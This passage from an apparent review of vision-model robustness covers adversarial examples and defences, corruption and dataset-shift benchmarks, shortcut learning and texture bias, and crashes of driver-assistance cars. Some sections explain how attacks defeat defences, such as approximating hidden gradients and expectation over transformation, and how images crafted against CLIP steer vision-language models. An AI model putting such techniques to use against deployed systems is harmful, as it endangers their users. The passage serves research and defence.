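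They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Their network kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests and 64 per cent against attackers who could not see its weights. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the corresponding figures exceeded 89 and 95 per cent. They found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", which was optimistic given that their network still misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks.

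### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences of this period were much weaker than they looked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they made it hard to calculate which way to change the pixels but did not remove the adversarial examples.

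Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of ten grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But the rounded image still looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the complete system forwards and ignored the rounding step during backpropagation. The resulting gradient was only approximate, but over many steps it was accurate enough to find adversarial examples.

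Other defences resized or altered the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient from one run was little use in the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations, a technique called expectation over transformation. Some defences passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid those calculations.

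These attacks defeated six of the seven defences, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent when each was used alone. The seventh, tested only on handwritten digits, kept 55 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure they had reported.

Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for whether an evaluation has gone wrong. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't. If an attacker may change the image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. These checks help, but defenders still have the harder job because they have to show that no attack works.

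### Randomized smoothing

Certified defences try to prove that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if one label has probability at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, then no change smaller than

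$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $R$ is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof considers the worst possible arrangement of the labels. When an image moves a distance $d$, the winning label loses the most probability if a flat boundary encloses all the images with that label on one side and the image moves straight towards the other side. Its probability then falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. With only two labels, it stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, which gives

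$$R = 0.5\times 1.28 \approx 0.64$$

The same radius holds with more labels, since the others can have a probability of at most 0.1.

This is a small distance for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, it allows a change of less than half a grey step in each. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which is already outside the guarantee. Fog, a sticker or a new viewpoint usually changes an image far more. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, and that answer may be wrong.

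To use the guarantee, a program must estimate $p_A$ from samples, which means running the network many times for one image. If 66 fresh noisy copies all receive the chosen label, the program can put $p_A$ at 0.9 or higher with 99.9 per cent confidence, because a lower probability would produce that result less than once in 1,000 attempts. If some copies receive a different label, the program needs more copies to establish the same bound. The network must also recognise objects through the added noise, which lowers its accuracy on clear photographs as the noise increases.

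### Altered road signs

Attackers outside the laboratory usually can't adjust every pixel in a camera's image, but they can change an object in front of the camera. Gupta and Passerone report that printed patches and stickers are among the most common physical attacks on vision models. In experiments, researchers have altered stop signs so that a classifier misclassified them as merge or speed-limit signs. These attacks make large changes to a small area, so defences against tiny changes across the whole image don't necessarily stop them.

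One objection is that a moving car sees the same sign in many frames, from different distances and angles and often in changing light. An alteration that works in one frame may fail in the next. Suppose a sticker fools a classifier in 30 per cent of frames and the car takes a majority vote over 11 of them. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong only about 8 per cent of the time.

But the errors in different frames need not be independent. An attacker can use expectation over transformation to design a pattern that works on average across many simulated distances and angles, and it may fool the classifier in most frames as the car approaches. A car that also uses maps and the behaviour of other traffic has further evidence about the sign, so fooling a classifier in a test does not establish that an altered sign would cause a crash. A vandal can also remove or cover the sign, which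 is easier than computing a pattern.

### Fragile features and the geometry of classes

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) mentions a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on features that predict the label but are fragile. For example, cats and dogs in photographs might differ in some faint texture that people never notice. A network that used this texture would do well on ordinary test images, but an attacker could reverse its answer by changing the texture without visibly changing the animal.

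On this account, a network has learned something true about its training images, and adversarial examples arise because it was trained only for ordinary accuracy. This also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same fragile features. It does less to explain why a small change can make a network assign almost any image to almost any class.

Salvatore and colleagues try to explain this with geometry. They consider all the images to which a network assigns a particular class with a probability above 0.9, and estimate in how many directions these images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

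$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent direction. It equals 1 if the images vary along a single line, and the total number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of a class had a value of about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently placed in a class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If the images a network calls "cat" extend in nearly every direction, then almost any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them.

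Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust networks had classes with far more dimensions than natural photographs. But this is a correlation, and adversarial training could reduce dimensions and improve robustness without one causing the other. Some of the measured dimensions may also come from the random noise that Salvatore and colleagues used as starting points for their sample images, since that noise already varies in nearly every direction.

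### More data and the comparison with people

Another explanation is that robust classification needs many more training images than ordinary classification. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far more data would help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make hundreds of millions more. They then trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the loss. With perfect generated images it takes the form

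$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they become.

Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack, up from a previous record of 71.07 per cent. More and better data helped, but the fitted formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Even reaching the human level they measured would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 leading processors of the time busy for 3,000 years. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method could change the prediction.

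To see whether people would also reach a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. On average, they labelled about 64 per cent correctly. If they had also labelled correctly every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. On the test set without those images, the network scored 79.49 per cent and people an estimated 96.46 per cent.

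Some of the network's apparent errors are therefore faults in the test. But the human accuracy of 90.46 per cent comes from only three researchers on the same team, who are not a representative sample. It is also not a worst-case accuracy for humans, because the images were designed to fool a network and nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool the researchers.

The record has since risen only slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the highest score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was 75.28 per cent, from a network modified after training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, which suggests that it used an older version of the list. The newest network in Bunzel's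 data dates from 2024, so the leaderboard showed no progress from 2025 or the first half of 2026. All such scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have the same weakness. Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 2,629 images that had fooled their network, and it labelled 44.12 per cent correctly, well below the human average. Nobody had designed those images to fool GPT-4, so an attack aimed at it could have lowered its accuracy further. Gupta and Passerone describe experiments in which researchers designed images to fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, then used them to make other large vision-language models give specific wrong responses, with a high success rate.

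Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural photographs varied in about 20. They found much the same for a string of random letters. Training on vast numbers of captioned images improves recognition in many other ways, but it has not removed adversarial examples.

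### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the results for the most robust network on three datasets, with all accuracies in per cent. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in the two CIFAR tests and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Under attack | Unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
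|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 93.60 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

Differences in network design account for part of these gaps. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparison combines published scores from different training methods, so these figures are estimates of how much adversarial training alone lowers accuracy.

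Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack is inherent. Suppose, for example, that an animal's shape gives the right label 95 per cent of the time and that small changes can't alter it. A faint texture gives the right label 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker can always reverse it. A network that relies on texture scores 99 per cent on ordinary images and zero under attack, while one that relies on shape scores 95 per cent on both. Any training method that rewards accuracy under attack will favour shape and give up four percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

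The conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears if the features that resist attack are also the best ones for classifying ordinary images. This may be nearly true for handwritten digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a large network's error rate on ordinary images from 1.14 to 0.78 per cent. Researchers cited by Bunzel argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy on harder images too. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study give this argument some support, because under the usual definition a network must keep calling an image a horse even after the attack has made it look like something else.

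Combining networks can also reduce the accuracy lost by making a network robust. On CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit, the smallest gap Bunzel found from the best ordinary network was 4.27 points, for a system that combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. The gap has narrowed since the first robust networks, but the theory does not establish how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable for real photographs.

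Making a network more resistant to attack can also make it less robust in other ways. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study training data that contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in those data but not in general. For example, in a well-known bird dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such cues, which lowers its accuracy on images such as a waterbird in a forest.

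Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on how strong the shortcut is and how easy the reliable feature is to learn. They analysed a linear classifier with one reliable feature and one shortcut. When the shortcut was only moderately common, small changes to every input during training reduced the classifier's reliance on it. When the shortcut held for nearly all the training data, the benefit remained only if the reliable feature was easier to learn. They confirmed this with artificial data, so it is still uncertain how well the result applies to photographs.

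## Ordinary image changes and shortcut learning, 2016 to 2020

Visual recognition systems can also fail without an attacker deliberately making adversarial examples. From 2016, researchers tested these systems on photographs degraded in ordinary ways and on new photographs of familiar objects, and accuracy fell in both cases.

### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C, the corruption test by Hendrycks and Dietterich described earlier, applies 15 corruptions at five severities to each photograph normally used to test ImageNet classifiers, giving 75 altered versions of each. Three corruptions add noise, four blur the image, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four alter the contrast, stretch small regions, enlarge the pixels or compress the file. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how networks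 handle corruptions they were not trained on.

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that a classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares the classifier with AlexNet:

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7. It did best on changes in brightness, with a corruption error of 57, and worst on frosted-glass blur, at 89.

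ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. To separate this advantage from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Suppose that fog raises AlexNet's average error to 80 per cent and ResNet-50's to 62 per cent. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62/80, or 78 per cent, so it appears more robust than AlexNet. But ResNet-50 has lost 38.1 points of accuracy and AlexNet has lost 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative score is 38.1/36.5, or 104 per cent. Its actual relative score, averaged over all the corruptions, was 105 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two networks, and that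 most of the apparent improvement came from better accuracy on uncorrupted images.

The relative score penalizes accurate networks slightly. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1, so very severe corruption will produce a larger drop for ResNet-50 even if both networks become useless. Some larger networks still did better on this measure too, including ResNeXt-101, which had a relative score of 80.1.

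Even tiny changes to an image could alter a model's answer. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which each frame differed only slightly from the one before. When they gradually resized the picture, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time.

Results on ImageNet-C are only indirect evidence of how well a network handles real weather. The benchmark simulates fog by laying a random pattern over a photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. ImageNet-C remains a standard benchmark, although researchers have since built a harder one, LAION-C, for networks trained on vast collections of web images.

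### Training on one kind of noise

An obvious remedy is to train networks on corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, which found that training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other types.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger experiment that compared people with three standard networks. Both had to put each photograph into one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck, so random guessing would give 6.25 per cent accuracy. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. They still did better than the networks under most of the 12 kinds of image degradation, with large gaps for noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong,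 one network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on degraded photographs. Each network beat people on the type of degradation it was trained on, so the design could handle heavy noise. But the improvement rarely carried over to other types. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other.

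Training on more kinds of image degradation did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds did well on all eight, but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on a type of noise that was not in their training images. A network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues measured human accuracy on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise, so their comparison with people is incomplete. They relied instead on informal comparisons, which suggested that people would do about equally well on both. This gap doesn't affect the results for the networks. Training for specific kinds of damage is still common. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) train a separate network for each distortion and report that ordinary retraining on corrupted images remains insufficient when the damage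 is severe.

### Collecting ImageNet again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to avoid any distribution shift. They repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's test set and collected 10,000 new photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Online workers selected the pictures that showed the named object from grids of 48 candidates. The networks were still roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original. The most accurate network fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0.

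Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. If $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a network's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its error rates on the distributions behind them, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The last term is how much the result depends on which photographs happen to end up in the new set. With 10,000 photographs, it is rarely more than one percentage point, far too little to explain the drop.

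The first term measures overfitting to the old test set. Developers had compared and tuned their networks on the same photographs for almost ten years, so the scores might have improved on those photographs alone. Later networks should then have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, the results closely followed the line

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

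with both accuracies in per cent. Every point gained on the old test set brought about 1.11 points on the new one, and the networks stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have lowered every network's score by the same amount, but they think the middle term, a difference between the distributions, is the main cause.

Recht and colleagues found support for this in how they had chosen the photographs. At least ten workers judged each candidate photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool, using different rules, and checked the labels in all three by hand.

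| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Match the frequencies found in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Require a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the photographs with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, and the accuracies of most networks in the study fell within a range of roughly that size. The networks were more accurate on photographs in which workers recognised the object more readily.

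A simple model of difficulty can explain why the results fell close to a line. Give each network a skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the photographs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Under the assumptions that Recht and colleagues make, accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$, raising the average difficulty from 0 to 0.4 lowers the accuracy of a network with skill 1.2 from 80 to 71 per cent, and that of a network with skill 0.2 from 56 to 44. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but it shows how a slightly harder test set could lower every score without changing the ranking. Other researchers later used such lines to define effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

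Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that the matching rule had made ImageNetV2 harder than intended, because a selection frequency based on about ten workers is only a rough estimate. Suppose each worker has an 80 per cent chance of selecting a clear photograph and a 50 per cent chance of selecting an ambiguous one. If 90 per cent of the photographs in the original test set are clear, ambiguous ones make up only about 2 per cent of those that eight out of ten workers select. If just 30 per cent of the new candidates are clear, ambiguous ones make up about 25 per cent. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore admits more ambiguous photographs to the new set.

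Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the true drop was less than 3.6 percentage points, a figure that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues cite in the revised version of *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than it first appeared. But in a similar experiment by Recht and colleagues with CIFAR-10, average human accuracy did not fall significantly on the new photographs that were hardest for the networks, which suggests that the networks were still more sensitive to difficulty than people were.

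### Unusual views and hard natural photographs

Other researchers collected photographs unlike those in ImageNet. Web photographs usually show a chair upright, in a room and from a familiar angle. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) created *ObjectNet* by asking online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions for how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. This meant a network could no longer use the usual pose or background to guess the object.

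ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113 classes, networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. To keep the test fair, Barbu and colleagues supplied no matching training set and prohibited researchers from adjusting a network to the photographs. They also gave each photograph a red border one pixel wide, to help researchers find copies that had leaked into a training set.

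Two later papers questioned the size of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that Barbu and colleagues ran the networks on whole, sometimes cluttered scenes instead of on individual objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the drop might simply reflect ImageNet's focus on individual objects, and tests this by cropping the photographs to boxes around the objects. Cropping recovered some of the lost accuracy, but most of the drop remained, so clutter was only part of the explanation.

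ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because a network got them wrong. They downloaded labelled photographs from several websites and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the right label a probability above 15 per cent. To keep the mistakes varied, they limited each confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, to 15 examples. Graduate students then selected clear photographs. Of the 81,413 photographs initially collected for dragonflies, 8,925 passed the first filter and 80 reached the final set.

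The finished test has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 per cent of them correctly, although ordinary networks usually score at least 90 per cent on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The score is low partly because the filter removed every photograph that earlier ResNet-50 networks could recognise, so the results for other networks are more informative. AlexNet scored 1.77 per cent, the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1 per cent, and a small vision transformer, which has a quite different design, scored 19.0 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would score about 90 per cent.

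ImageNet-A shows that very different networks make errors on the same photographs. These errors were also hard to remove. After Hendrycks and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A, it still classified less than 2 per cent of the remaining photographs correctly. The test does not measure how often such errors occur. About 11 per cent of the dragonfly photographs passed the first filter, but nobody had yet checked that these were clear and correctly labelled.

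Many mistakes had recognisable causes. Networks tended to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, even when no nail, shovel or bird was present. Other mistakes were erratic, as when a network identified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel in different pictures.

### Shortcut learning

Mistaking a feeder for a hummingbird is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that often appears with an object instead of the object itself. The boats and water of Torralba and Efros are another example. In a well-known case from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, a classifier recognised cows in alpine pastures but did badly when the cows were on a beach.

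Beery and colleagues studied the problem using camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal passes. Pictures from the same trap have nearly the same background, so a network can learn which animals usually appear at each site without learning enough about the animals themselves. Networks made far more errors on pictures from new sites than on new pictures from the training sites.

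Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that ignores the animal and labels every image with grass "cow" and every image with sand "camel" is right 95 per cent of the time. On images where 95 per cent of the cows stand on sand and 95 per cent of the camels stand on grass, the same classifier is right only 5 per cent of the time.

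Ordinary training favours the background because it is often easier to learn than the object. In a photo of a cow on grass, the grass covers much of the picture and has a distinctive colour, while the cow's outline changes whenever the animal or the camera moves. Once the network has learned to use the grass, learning the outline reduces its training error by less.

A common training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right label. In a classifier with two labels, the strength with which each image pushes the score towards the right answer is $1-p$. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5 for every image, so 100 images push with a total strength of 50. Once the network gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually goes with the background, the total is

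$$95\times0.05+5\times0.95=9.5$$

The 95 typical images now have little effect on training, and the training signal for learning an animal's shape has fallen by 81 per cent. Longer training may still teach the network to recognise the shape, but a large network can memorise the few exceptions instead.

Using the background can even be the best strategy for the training distribution. Suppose the network has also learned to recognise an animal's shape, but shape is right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the background. If the two cues make independent errors and both animals are equally common, the ideal classifier weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$ for the background and $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$ for the shape. When the cues disagree, the classifier should therefore follow the background and call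 a cow on sand a camel. Always following the shape would lower its accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent on photographs from the same source as the training set.

The overall score on a test set drawn from that source will not reveal the problem. Suppose a second classifier uses only shape and recognises 95 per cent of animals on any background. On 1,000 test photographs, both classifiers score about 95 per cent. Only 50 photographs show an animal on the less common background, and the background classifier gets all 50 wrong, while the shape classifier misses two or three. An engineer could find the shortcut by scoring these photographs separately, but would first need to suspect it and label the backgrounds. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no such photographs to score.

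### Texture and shape

Texture can also be a shortcut. A patch of grey, wrinkled skin usually belongs to an elephant, so a network can often recognise the animal without its outline. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for this shortcut in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another.

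Someone who calls such a picture a cat is using its shape, and someone who calls it an elephant is using its texture. The researchers counted both kinds of answer and calculated

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

When shown cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, people nearly always chose the shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks usually chose the texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then redrew the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The textures no longer matched the labels, so the network had to rely more on shape. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in most cue-conflict images.

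Training on stylised photographs also made networks more robust, but only to some kinds of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding stylised photographs to the ordinary training images reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. On ImageNet-A, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that stylised training raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. The difference may arise because noise can ruin fine texture while leaving outlines visible, whereas many ImageNet-A photographs have misleading backgrounds or unusual poses.

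A stronger preference for shape does not guarantee greater robustness either. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Networks with more of this training classified images by shape rather than texture more often, but were less robust to random image degradations. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50 per cent.

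Texture bias also depends on data augmentation, which means altering training images to add variety. Hermann and colleagues found in 2020 that random cropping, a routine augmentation, made networks favour texture more, while altering colours or adding blur and noise made them favour it less. A tight crop may show an animal's fur without its outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. Texture bias therefore comes partly from how convolutional networks are trained.

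Augmentation can also explain differences in robustness that seem to have another cause. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that SimCLR networks, which learn from images without labels, were unusually robust to uniform noise and low contrast. But networks trained on labelled images with the same augmentations were equally robust, so learning without labels was not the reason.

Another objection is that the shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a network chooses the shape in 200 of 1,000 images, the texture in 300 and something else in 500, its shape bias is 40 per cent. A network that chooses the shape in 400 images and the texture in 600 has the same score, although every answer matches one of the two cues.

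Burgert and colleagues avoided this forced choice in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They suppressed shape, texture or colour in images and measured how this affected people and networks. They concluded that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as short edges and contours, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence.

Robert Geirhos still defends the earlier interpretation. In his contribution to the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), he argues that ImageNet classification is too easy, so networks can succeed by using textures or backgrounds. This is his opinion, and he presents no new experiment to support it. The two results can both be true, because cue-conflict images test which cue a network follows when two conflict, while suppression tests how much accuracy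 it loses when one is missing. A network could depend heavily on short edges in ordinary photographs and still classify an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant.

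## Driving crashes that exposed perception failures, 2016 to 2023

Reports on four serious crashes between 2016 and 2023 show what happened when a neural network's output controlled a car, because the cars recorded the last seconds of each drive. Tests on photographs measure only how often a network is wrong. Two of the cars were Teslas whose drivers had to supervise the software at all times, one was an Uber test car with an employee at the wheel, and one was a Cruise robotaxi with no driver. The Tesla and Uber crashes were investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents but does not assign blame.

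### Crossing trailers in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was going 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died. He had switched on Autopilot, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead and steers to keep it in its lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's records contain no sign that its software identified the truck. The car did not slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes.

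Tesla had designed the warning and emergency braking to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object the software couldn't classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The design did not cover a trailer crossing the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas. According to the NTSB, a Model S on a test track avoided most collisions with vehicles ahead of it, but neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The agency closed the inquiry without finding a defect.

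The Williston crash was a failure of perception, but not a malfunction. The software never reported the truck as an object, so the car kept to its set speed. Tesla suggested in June 2016 that the trailer's white side had been hard to see against a bright sky. Investigators could not check this because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. The system's design is enough to explain the crash, and a trailer of another colour might have made no difference.

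The car was also outside its operational design domain. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways. Tesla's software could identify the type of road from map data but still let the driver use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for.

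A very similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a trailer that was crossing the highway at about 11 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The trailer again sheared off the roof, and the driver died. Land Line's *NTSB*, an account of the early findings, put the car's speed at 68 mph and reported no sign that either the driver or Autopilot had tried to avoid the truck. Tesla had made Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers stricter after Williston, but that change did not help the software detect a crossing trailer.

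### A misread lane in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, after its software made a mistake about the lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the crash. The car was approaching a point where a ramp splits off from US Highway 101. The painted lines on either side of such a split enclose a widening triangle of tarmac, which can look like another lane until it ends at a barrier.

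Autopilot steered left into the triangle. There was now no vehicle ahead, so the cruise control accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph, towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the end of the barrier, and the driver died. Investigators attributed the steering error to limitations in the vision software. The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of barrier.

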